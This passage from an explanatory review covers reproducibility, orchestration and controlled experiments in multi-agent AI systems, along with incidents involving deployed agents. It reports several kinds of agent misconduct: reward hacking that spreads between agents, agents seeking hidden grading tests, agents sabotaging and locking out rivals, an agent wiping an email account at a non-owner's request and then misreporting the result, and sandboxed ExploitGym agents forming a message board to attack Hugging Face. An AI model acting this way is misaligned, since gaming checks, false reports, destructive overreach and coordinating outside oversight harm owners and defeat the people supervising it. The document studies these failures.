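The last row corresponds to five sub-agents with 50 choices each. For a path of 50 choices to match 90% of the time, the agent would have to make the usual choice 99.8% of the time at each step.

These figures hold even if the choices aren't independent, as long as each choice matches 98% of the time when all the earlier ones have matched. But assuming independence is misleading about what happens after the first difference. If choices were independent, a run of 50 choices would depart from the usual path once on average and then rejoin it. Runs seldom rejoin it, because models read their own earlier output. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again to a busy server. In most cases the two answers agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch almost no tokens matched at the same position.

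*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this effect in agents. The researchers tested three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) on the 500 software faults of SWE-Bench Verified. They ran each model in two harnesses, using both temperature 0 and the temperature its developers recommend in each harness. They repeated each of these 12 configurations for a total of ten runs, which gave 60,000 traces.

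An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of faults repaired, depending on the configuration. DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4%. Setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow the spread in any configuration and widened it in some. It also cut DeepSWE-preview's average score in the simpler harness from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. Lowering the temperature to make an agent more predictable may therefore reduce its performance without making its results more consistent.

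These totals hide most of the variation, because a task that succeeds only in the first run cancels out one that succeeds only in the second. Bjarnason and colleagues also used their ten runs to estimate what happens if an agent attempts every task five times.

| Share of tasks solved | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 in nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| In a single run, on average | 34.4% | 63.5% |
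| At least once in five runs | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| In all five runs | 15.5% | 49.1% |

By subtraction, DeepSWE-preview would succeed in some runs and fail in others on about 37% of the tasks, and Devstral-2 would do so on about 27%. A company that knows only an agent's average success rate can predict how many of 500 faults it will repair, but not whether it will repair a particular one.

The runs separated almost immediately. With DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median position of the first difference between two runs was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, in traces of a thousand tokens or more. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a framework for building websites. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check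 the source code. This difference in wording gave no indication that one of the runs would fail. The first run searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and made a correct repair.

Confirming a small difference between published scores therefore takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement of two points takes about nine runs of each agent, and one point about 36. AOrchestra's two-point lead on SWE-Bench with Claude-4.5-haiku came from a single run on 100 tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. The measured spread may also understate the variation in systems with an orchestrator. Neither harness shortened or summarised the context, whereas AOrchestra has a model write a new summary after every sub-agent. These summaries are sampled, so they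 can differ between runs, and later decisions depend on them.

### Which parts of a run stay the same

Two runs can differ in their wording and still do the same things. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending a message. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, producing 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models.

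The study scores the order of tools and the arguments (the details that an agent passes to a tool, such as a search phrase or a date) separately. For tool order, it counts how many insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one run's list of tools into the other's:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes / length of the longer list)

If one run of the payment-code system reads, edits and tests, and another reads, searches, edits and tests, they differ by one insertion. The longer run has four steps, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For arguments, the study compares the two runs step by step and divides the number of details they share by the number of distinct details across both.

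Average similarity was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. The gap comes partly from the scoring. In the payment-code example, the extra search shifts every later step by one place, so the study would compare an edit with a search and a test with an edit. Argument consistency could then be at most 0.33, even if the two runs passed identical arguments to every tool they both used. Two calls that agree on one of two arguments also score only 0.33. Tool order may well be more stable than arguments, but the two figures are not on the same scale.

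Both scores fell when requests were vague, such as "Get me ready for the investor call". Argument consistency dropped from 0.72 on clearly specified tasks to 0.52 on vague ones, and tool order dropped from 0.89 to 0.79. If the same holds for sub-agents, a vague brief from an orchestrator adds to the variation in everything that follows.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and suggests that a monitor could catch most deviations by checking only those steps. But the runs were short, with about two tool calls on easy tasks and three on hard ones, so two steps made up most of a typical run. The study gives little evidence about where a run of 50 steps would diverge.

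Agents completed 90.2% of attempts correctly where tool order was most consistent, compared with 61.2% where it was least consistent. Argument consistency had no detectable relationship with success. The marking scheme partly explains these results. It automatically failed any run that skipped a required tool, but it accepted any argument that matched a broad pattern, so harmless differences such as "Alice" and "alice" did not count against a run.

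Some of the arguments an agent passes to tools have to be exact. For example, a cloud storage service may issue a signed web address that stops working after a few minutes or if a single character changes. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 33 tasks with such requirements. On each task, an agent could call the right tools in the right order and still fail. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the conditions in 77.8% of its attempts.

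Arguments matter especially for an orchestrator, because it starts a sub-agent with a tool call whose arguments are the sub-agent's entire configuration. Two AOrchestra runs that each delegate three times and then finish have a tool-order similarity of 1, even if their sub-agents have different models, tools and instructions. A high tool-order score therefore doesn't show whether an orchestrator builds the same team in both runs.

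### What happened when code fixed the order of steps

If most failures come from an agent choosing different steps, one response is to take that choice away. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) tested this with two tasks. An agent calculated the expected losses on a portfolio of twelve loans, four of which contained deliberate errors, and classified the ten clauses of a contract. Both tasks had four stages in a fixed order: load the data, validate it, calculate or classify, and report.

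The experiment used two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, at a low temperature, and compared three arrangements:

- **Unconstrained:** the agent had all the tools and decided for itself how to proceed.
- **Fixed steps:** ordinary code moved the agent through the four stages, allowed exactly one tool in each, checked the tool's output and limited the number of retries.
- **Fixed steps and plan check:** the agent also had to submit a plan before it could use any tool. The plan was a list that paired each stage with a tool. If it did not match the permitted sequence, the code asked for a new one, up to two times by default, and then stopped the run.

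Dhage ran each combination of task, model and arrangement 100 times, for 1,200 runs in all. The main measure was the share of each combination's 100 runs whose complete trace, including the plan, exactly matched the most common trace for that combination.

| Task and model | Unconstrained | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
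| Loans, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Fixing the steps on its own made runs repeat exactly more often for Gemma on the loans and less often for both models on the contract. It had no clear effect for the other model on the loans. Dhage classes the three changes as statistically significant. A standard two-sided comparison of the counts is less decisive, with a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) of about 0.01 for Gemma on the contract, but 0.07 and 0.08 for the other two.

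In runs that succeeded, the order of tools, the order of stages and the final output were almost identical, with or without the fixed steps. The traces differed mostly because the agent also wrote a free-text plan at the start, and its wording varied. One run might call the first step "load_document" and another "Load Document", and the measure counted these as different traces. The rise and fall in the second column therefore mostly reflect which phrasing was most common in each batch of 100 runs.

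The plan check then raised the rate to 1.00 in three cases and 0.98 in the fourth, Qwen on the loans. (The paper's abstract gives 1.00 for all four, but its results table has 0.98 for this case.) In the two runs that did not match, Qwen failed to call a required tool even after several retries. Agents completed 98% to 100% of runs correctly with the plan check, but they had already completed at least 97% correctly without it.

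With the plan check, both models used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than when unconstrained. Qwen also finished 14% to 25% sooner. Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, possibly because it needed more attempts to produce a valid plan, though Dhage did not count the attempts.

Part of the improvement came from a change in what the software recorded. Once a plan passed the check, the log stored the approved pairs of stages and tools instead of the model's own wording. Each task had only one permitted sequence, with one tool per stage, so every plan that passed produced the same log entry. The experiment does not separate this effect from any change in what the agents did. Recalculating the rate for the first two sets of traces without the plan text would have separated them. The tools, stages and outputs already matched in nearly all successful runs, so the recalculated rates might have been close to 1.00.

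Mandl and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that researchers can measure the effect of such controls. Their own definition of equivalence compares only the properties that later steps depend on. No later step used the wording of the plans, so differences in wording would not have counted. A measure that counts every difference can make a stable system look erratic, and can then make a change in record-keeping look like a gain in control.

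The experiment shows that ordinary code can hold a small model to a fixed procedure for 100 runs with few failures and without making it less accurate. This is useful for an auditor who needs every loan to go through validation. But people chose the stages, their order and the tools before the first run. Neither task in the experiment had an orchestrator that chose its own team, and Dhage warns against applying the results to tasks that branch or call for judgement.

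The same plan check would have a much weaker effect on the payment-code system. Its owner could require a plan that lists every sub-agent with its model and tools, and reject any plan that gives any sub-agent both the order database and web search. But for a team of five, about 62 billion assignments of models and tools satisfy that rule, while each of Dhage's tasks has only one valid plan. The check would keep the system within the owner's bounds, but the system could still choose a different plan on each run.

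### What a test of a self-configuring system would have to measure

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) reports the nearest existing measurement. In its system, three permanent agents plan and supervise the work and create other agents to suit each task. Khurana ran the system three times on 100 database questions, at temperature 0 and with fixed seeds where the provider allowed them. The three runs either all passed or all failed on 93 questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79 with GPT-4o and 78 with DeepSeek-3.2.

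Khurana calls these questions deterministic, but this describes only whether the runs passed or failed. The system could create a different team in each of the three runs and still pass every time, or fail in three different ways. Sonnet failed 28 of its 93 stable questions in all three runs. Three runs are also too few to establish that a result is stable, since a question that the system answers correctly 90% of the time would give three identical results in 73% of such tests. The questions were also simple, and most needed only a query on one table, which left little reason to vary the team.

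A better test would start from tasks that a competent person could organise in several ways. The researchers would give the system the same request many times, each time with a fresh copy of the same files and the same tool results, and record the configuration separately from the outcome:

| What to record in each run | How to compare runs |
|---|---|
| Number of sub-agents, their models and their tools | Exact match, since these come from short lists |
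| Order of the work and who receives whose results | Similarity of the two graphs |
| Instructions and context | The goals, files and prohibitions they contain, ignoring the wording |
| Attempts to break a bound, including those the harness blocked | Rate per run |
| Final result | The properties that later steps depend on |
| Tokens and time | Average and spread |

The third row is the hardest. Exact matching would repeat the problem with the free-text plans, because two briefs can ask for the same thing in different words. Ignoring the text would miss a brief that leaves out "change nothing". Researchers could have another model extract the goals and prohibitions, but they would first have to run that model several times on the same brief to find out how much its answers vary.

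The test would also have to separate the orchestrator's choices from chance in the work of the sub-agents. Let *Y* be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *C* be the configuration the orchestrator chose. The variance of *Y* then splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = average of Var(*Y* | *C*) + variance of E(*Y* | *C*)

When an orchestrator chooses a configuration for each run, the variance in outcomes has two parts. One remains when the same configuration runs again, and the other comes from the orchestrator choosing configurations with different chances of success. Suppose it picks one team half the time, which succeeds in 90% of runs, and another team the other half, which succeeds in 50%. The overall success rate is 70% and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Rerunning a fixed team leaves an average variance of (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17, and the remaining 0.04 comes from the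 choice of team. Fixing the team would therefore remove about a fifth of the variance on average, and always using the better team would raise the success rate to 90%.

Measuring the two parts requires saving a configuration and running it again. This is straightforward for a Claude Code script or a Conductor plan, which exists in full before the work begins. AOrchestra writes each sub-agent's configuration after reading the previous sub-agent's results, so researchers would have to save a run partway through, sample the orchestrator's next decision many times, and continue the run from each one. Comparing the results with those of a fixed workflow for the same task would show how much consistency the owner gains by giving up the orchestrator's choices, and how doing so affects success rate, token use and running time.

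Rare events need the most runs. If the orchestrator never tries the forbidden pair of tools in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Testing 20 configurations 20 times each would take 400 runs for a single task, which would cost about $316 at AOrchestra's average of $0.79 per GAIA question.

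## Controlled experiments on teams of agents

Repeated runs show how much a system's behaviour varies when its set-up stays the same. A controlled experiment changes one part of the set-up, such as which agents may talk to each other or a single sentence in the instructions, and measures how the system's behaviour changes.

### Five structures on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents:

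- a single agent
- independent agents, whose answers the system joins together without comparing them
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results
- a decentralised team, in which all the agents debate with one another
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents

The experiments covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations in the current version of the paper. Every structure had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, so the agents in a team had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone. The budget averaged about 4,800 tokens per attempt. The table shows the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

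| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

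Centralised teams produced the largest gain, raising success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. Independent agents produced the largest drop, cutting success on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative decrease of 70.0%. The average change across all the teams was −0.3%.

Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read company filings while another reads the news, but crafting does not. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The extra messages used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

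Kim and colleagues also give each structure an error amplification factor, which estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. With a single agent set at 1, the factor is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised teams. The factor does not measure how often agents fail, and failure rates differed much less. On average, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralised teams the ratio was about 1.01.

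The error amplification factor is also not the quantity in the simple failure formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Under that formula, *n* workers fail at most *n* times as often as one, and the teams in the main comparison had at most four agents, so the factor could not exceed four. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance in the study's regression (p = 0.658). However, the regression used a single value per structure for all six benchmarks, so it had little chance of separating the effect of amplification from other differences between the structures.

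### Predicting the best structure

The regression predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the numbers of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. For configurations left out of the fitting, it picked the best of the five structures 87% of the time, against 20% for a random choice. It was much weaker at predicting the success rate itself, accounting for about 37% of the variation between configurations (cross-validated R² = 0.373). The two results are compatible because a formula that predicts 40% for a single agent and 50% for a team picks correctly even if the true rates are 20% and 30%.

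The detailed measures of coordination add very little to a formula with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, which reaches an R² of 0.360. The 87% figure also applies to new configurations on familiar benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark are much harder to predict.

They also derive a rule of thumb that extra agents help when a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks and hurt when it solves more. The rule was right about whether extra agents helped or hurt for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but each combination had only 20 tasks, so the success rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

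Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, with another model playing the customer. The team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser. It did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task area that passed their basic checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, it scored 13 and 22 points lower.

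A fault in the team's configuration may explain part of this. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders to change data exactly as written. The tie also became a 10-point gain for the team when Yang and Shi had a different model play the customer. The owner of the payment-code system would therefore learn more from trying both arrangements on real refund complaints than from applying a threshold measured elsewhere.

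### Models that build their own teams

People designed the teams in both of these studies. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models create and coordinate teams themselves. As in AOrchestra, the orchestrator configures each sub-agent during the run and cannot do the work itself. The harness also hides part of the task material from it. The benchmark has eight kinds of task with 50 examples each. All orchestrators draw on the same pool of sub-agent models, so differences in score come mainly from how each orchestrator uses the sub-agents. The table shows five of the ten orchestrators.

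| Orchestrator | Average score over eight tasks | Downloading the right files | Finding the cause of a software failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 67.1 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 21.7 | 0.0 |

On the download task, changing only the orchestrator moved the score from 22 to 88. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained to run sub-agents in parallel, kept the most sub-agents running at once but came ninth out of ten on average. It also saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Kimi was not running in its own harness, which may have hurt its performance.

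Gao and colleagues had a model grade how well each orchestrator split the task, delegated it and combined the results. Combining was consistently the weakest of the three. An orchestrator can therefore start a sensible team, get useful reports back and still produce a poor answer, and a check on the team's configuration would not reveal the problem.

Orchestrators did better when their context included notes from earlier runs. The notes raised GPT-5.4's score from 10.0 to 16.4 on finding the causes of failures, and from 48.2 to 54.7 on writing long texts. They included workflows, practical tips and profiles of how each sub-agent model had performed. Removing the profiles lowered scores the most, by about 2.5 points on average, so orchestrators seem to choose models without knowing enough about them. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so they might help less on new kinds of work.

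The study's single-agent comparisons used the weaker models from the sub-agent pool and did not test GPT-5.4 alone, so they do not show that a strong model gains from leading a team. The main results also give only one score per model and task, so they do not show how much the teams differed between runs.

How often an orchestrator picks a model is a poor measure of how much that model matters. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (Ghosh, Nath and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trained orchestrator that passes work among ten small models, and measured how sensitive its choices were to each model's output. Some models that it picked often had little influence on its choices, and some that it rarely picked were critical. The order in which it used the models also still varied after training.

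### Naming a leader

Telling an agent in its prompt that it is the coordinator appears to have very little effect. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, mostly in teams of up to eight, wrote small programs. When one agent's prompt named it the coordinator, messages did not become centred on that agent, and the team did not reliably succeed more often.

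The task had much more influence on how the agents organised themselves. Nearly every agent messaged every other agent when each held part of a specification, but they exchanged few messages when each owned one step in a chain. One eight-step chain failed in all ten runs because the agents never agreed whether to round after every step or once at the end. They discussed rounding in every run, but no agent was responsible for deciding. The payment-code system could fail in the same way if one sub-agent rounds the tax on each item and another rounds it on the total.

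Destefanis and Aste also collected two sets of runs without a coordinator, using identical prompts and the same model version on overlapping dates. The number of messages grew with team size at almost the same rate in both sets for the chained task, but at incompatible rates for the shared specification. Even an average over many runs may therefore fail to repeat when agents have more freedom in how they organise the work.

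Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger project in which 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad.

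Changing the model made a large difference. In groups of 80, agents using Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code and left most of them unresolved. Agents using Opus 4.8 merged most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents using Claude Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

Most of the agents in Anthropic's experiments were peers, each with its own machine, rather than sub-agents configured by an orchestrator. The agent with the title of chief executive could assign work, but an orchestrator can also decide which tools and context the other agents get. The results suggest that a title in a prompt is a weak control, but they do not show that a real orchestrator makes no difference.

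### Copies that make the same choices

Agents built on one model often make the same choice even when they have countless options. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named their branch (a separate line of changes to the code) "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue all sent constant requests to try to get their own work through. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs.

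Similar agents are also less useful as checks on each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a paper on trading agents, gives the formula for how far the average of *N* agents varies when their deviations are correlated. If each agent's deviation has variance σ² and the average correlation between two agents is ρ, then

Var(average) = (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

Averaging the answers of more agents reduces the independent part of their error but not the part they share. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, *N* agents are worth only *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two answers from the same small model, on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. At that correlation, thirty copies are worth about 1.1 independent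 estimators. For answers from different models the correlation was 0.591, which would make thirty models worth about 1.7.

More accurate models do not solve this. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model infer what a teammate was doing. A single copy was wrong 32% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. All three copies were wrong together 16% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus 5.5. If the errors had been independent, those figures would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. When one copy of Opus 5.5 was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times out of five.

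Shared errors make failure less likely when every part of the work has to be right, as with the five workers who read the same outdated tax rate, but more likely when one agent checks another. Suppose one sub-agent in the shop repairs the code, a second reviews the repair, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If the job fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. Using the same model to do the work and review it therefore removes much of the protection a review is supposed to give.

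### Missed facts and conflicting instructions

Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, and each deciding fact was known to only one agent. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An orchestrator could collect such facts from its sub-agents, but only if it asks for them in its briefs and the sub-agents include them in their summaries.

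In one experiment, three copies of the same model received contradictory instructions to rewrite a single program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work and sometimes to lock one another out. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

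Each of the three instructions was reasonable by itself, so checking the briefs one at a time would have found nothing wrong. An orchestrator could create the same kind of conflict by telling one sub-agent to move the tax calculation to a new file and another to keep it where it is. Finding the conflict in advance means comparing the briefs with each other, and they are written in free text.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

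*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. The study includes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand.

Every agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated. In teams, each agent could also open a record of its teammates' code from the previous round. Software labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not, so the label rewarded cheating.

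Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. An orchestrator could easily put such a sentence in a brief, and rules about tools or permissions would not detect it.

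Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. All 84 of its agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test instead of copying it.

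Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another, agents saw a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, but copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents a way to pass a test that honest code always fails. A gate can therefore keep a bad patch out of the shop while the patch still influences sub-agents that read it. Deleting rejected work from the shared record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

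Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one the system had accepted. Handing over to a new agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time when they continued in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty record.

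The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and reached 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because in a separate experiment seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

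On a second problem, with the same model, rule and planted cheater, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Destefanis and Aste saw related behaviour that nobody had planted. Their agents searched for the hidden tests that would grade their work, although no prompt mentioned doing so. In 244 further runs, the researchers replaced the hidden files with decoys, and agents still tried to reach them about four-fifths of the time.

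### Why similar agents can form an unpredictable group

Copies of one model respond alike to whatever they see, so a small change in what they share can change the behaviour of nearly all of them at once. Thirty copies are therefore not necessarily easier to predict than thirty different people. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence about acceptance made cheating several times more common. When agents could see one cheat that had been accepted, most of them broke a rule that the same model usually follows when it works alone. Someone who knows the model but not which message or piece of code will reach the agents first cannot predict what the group will do.

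Large groups can be more predictable than small ones. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of agents that meet in pairs and score points for choosing the same one of two words. In a small group, chance early matches can decide which word the group settles on. Above a certain size, groups that reach agreement always settle on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

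The winning word was not always the one that individual agents preferred. For the pair "her" and "his", agents from four models had nearly identical preferences when tested alone, yet groups settled on "her" for two of the models and "his" for the other two. Predicting a group's choice therefore requires testing groups of a similar size. A larger group does not ensure a good result, either. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that the pull of the majority stayed as strong or grew slightly stronger as groups increased from 20 to 500 agents.

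### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these tasks are small and have a known right answer. Kim and colleagues allowed about 4,800 tokens per attempt, whereas Claude Code warns its users only when it expects a workflow to use more than 1.5 million. A short attempt leaves no time for a shared memory to go stale or for a customer to change the request. The models Kim and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. If newer models solve more of the same tasks alone, then under the 45% rule teams would be the better choice for fewer of them.

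Other features of the experiments probably exaggerate the problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a faulty test that honest work could not pass. No one knows how often a first cheat appears in deployed teams. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and often different models.

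Laboratory agents may also have more access than they would get at work. The three agents with conflicting instructions could lock one another out because they had administrator rights on their shared machine. A sub-agent with only the file-reading tool would lack those rights.

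## What deployed systems have done

Agents in a laboratory usually start fresh, work on a small task and stop, whereas deployed agents may run for weeks, keep files from earlier sessions and receive messages from people who have no authority over them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes what happened when twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents of this kind for two weeks in February 2026.

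### Agents that could edit their own instructions

The six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, long-term memory and tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a human owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord chat server, where people other than its owner could write to it. On every turn, OpenClaw loaded the agent's personality and standing instructions into its context from text files. The agent could rewrite these files and run any command on its machine. No gate of the kind described earlier checked a proposed change before the next turn.

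An agent called Ash cut off its own access to email while trying to protect a secret. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to keep a fictional password confidential, and Ash agreed. Ash later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it looked for other ways and eventually offered to reset the whole email account on its machine, which it called a "nuclear" solution. The researcher approved this twice. Ash ran the reset, lost access to its mail and reported that the reset was complete, without reliably checking that the password was gone.

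Ash lacked the narrow tool but still did damage because it had a much broader one. The approval was no safeguard either, because it came from someone with no authority over the account. In the shop, a sub-agent with no tool for deleting an order could likewise wipe the order database if it could run any command on the machine that holds it. A static check of tool lists therefore has to consider everything the broadest tool can do.

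Another failure came from an instruction that sounded complete but didn't say when to stop. The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same messages repeatedly. They first had the agent devise its own way of tracking its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. It took them several days to get the instruction right.

In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed they had not. An orchestrator that reads only its sub-agents' reports would have accepted these false reports and based later work on them.

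Shapira and colleagues invited people to break the agents. A single example is enough to show that a weakness exists, but the study did not estimate how often such failures occur. The researchers also gave the agents more access than OpenClaw does by default, and ignored its advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. OpenClaw lets an agent schedule its own work, but these agents very rarely did so, and they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously.

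### A group that nobody had set up

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone formed a group and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw, and had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Two staff members from the research organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research examined the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared service for installing software into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

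Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

A static check of OpenAI's configuration would have shown thousands of unconnected agents. The agents became connected by reading text on a shared board, which added other agents' findings and requests to their context. Many agents took on work they found there.

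The board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

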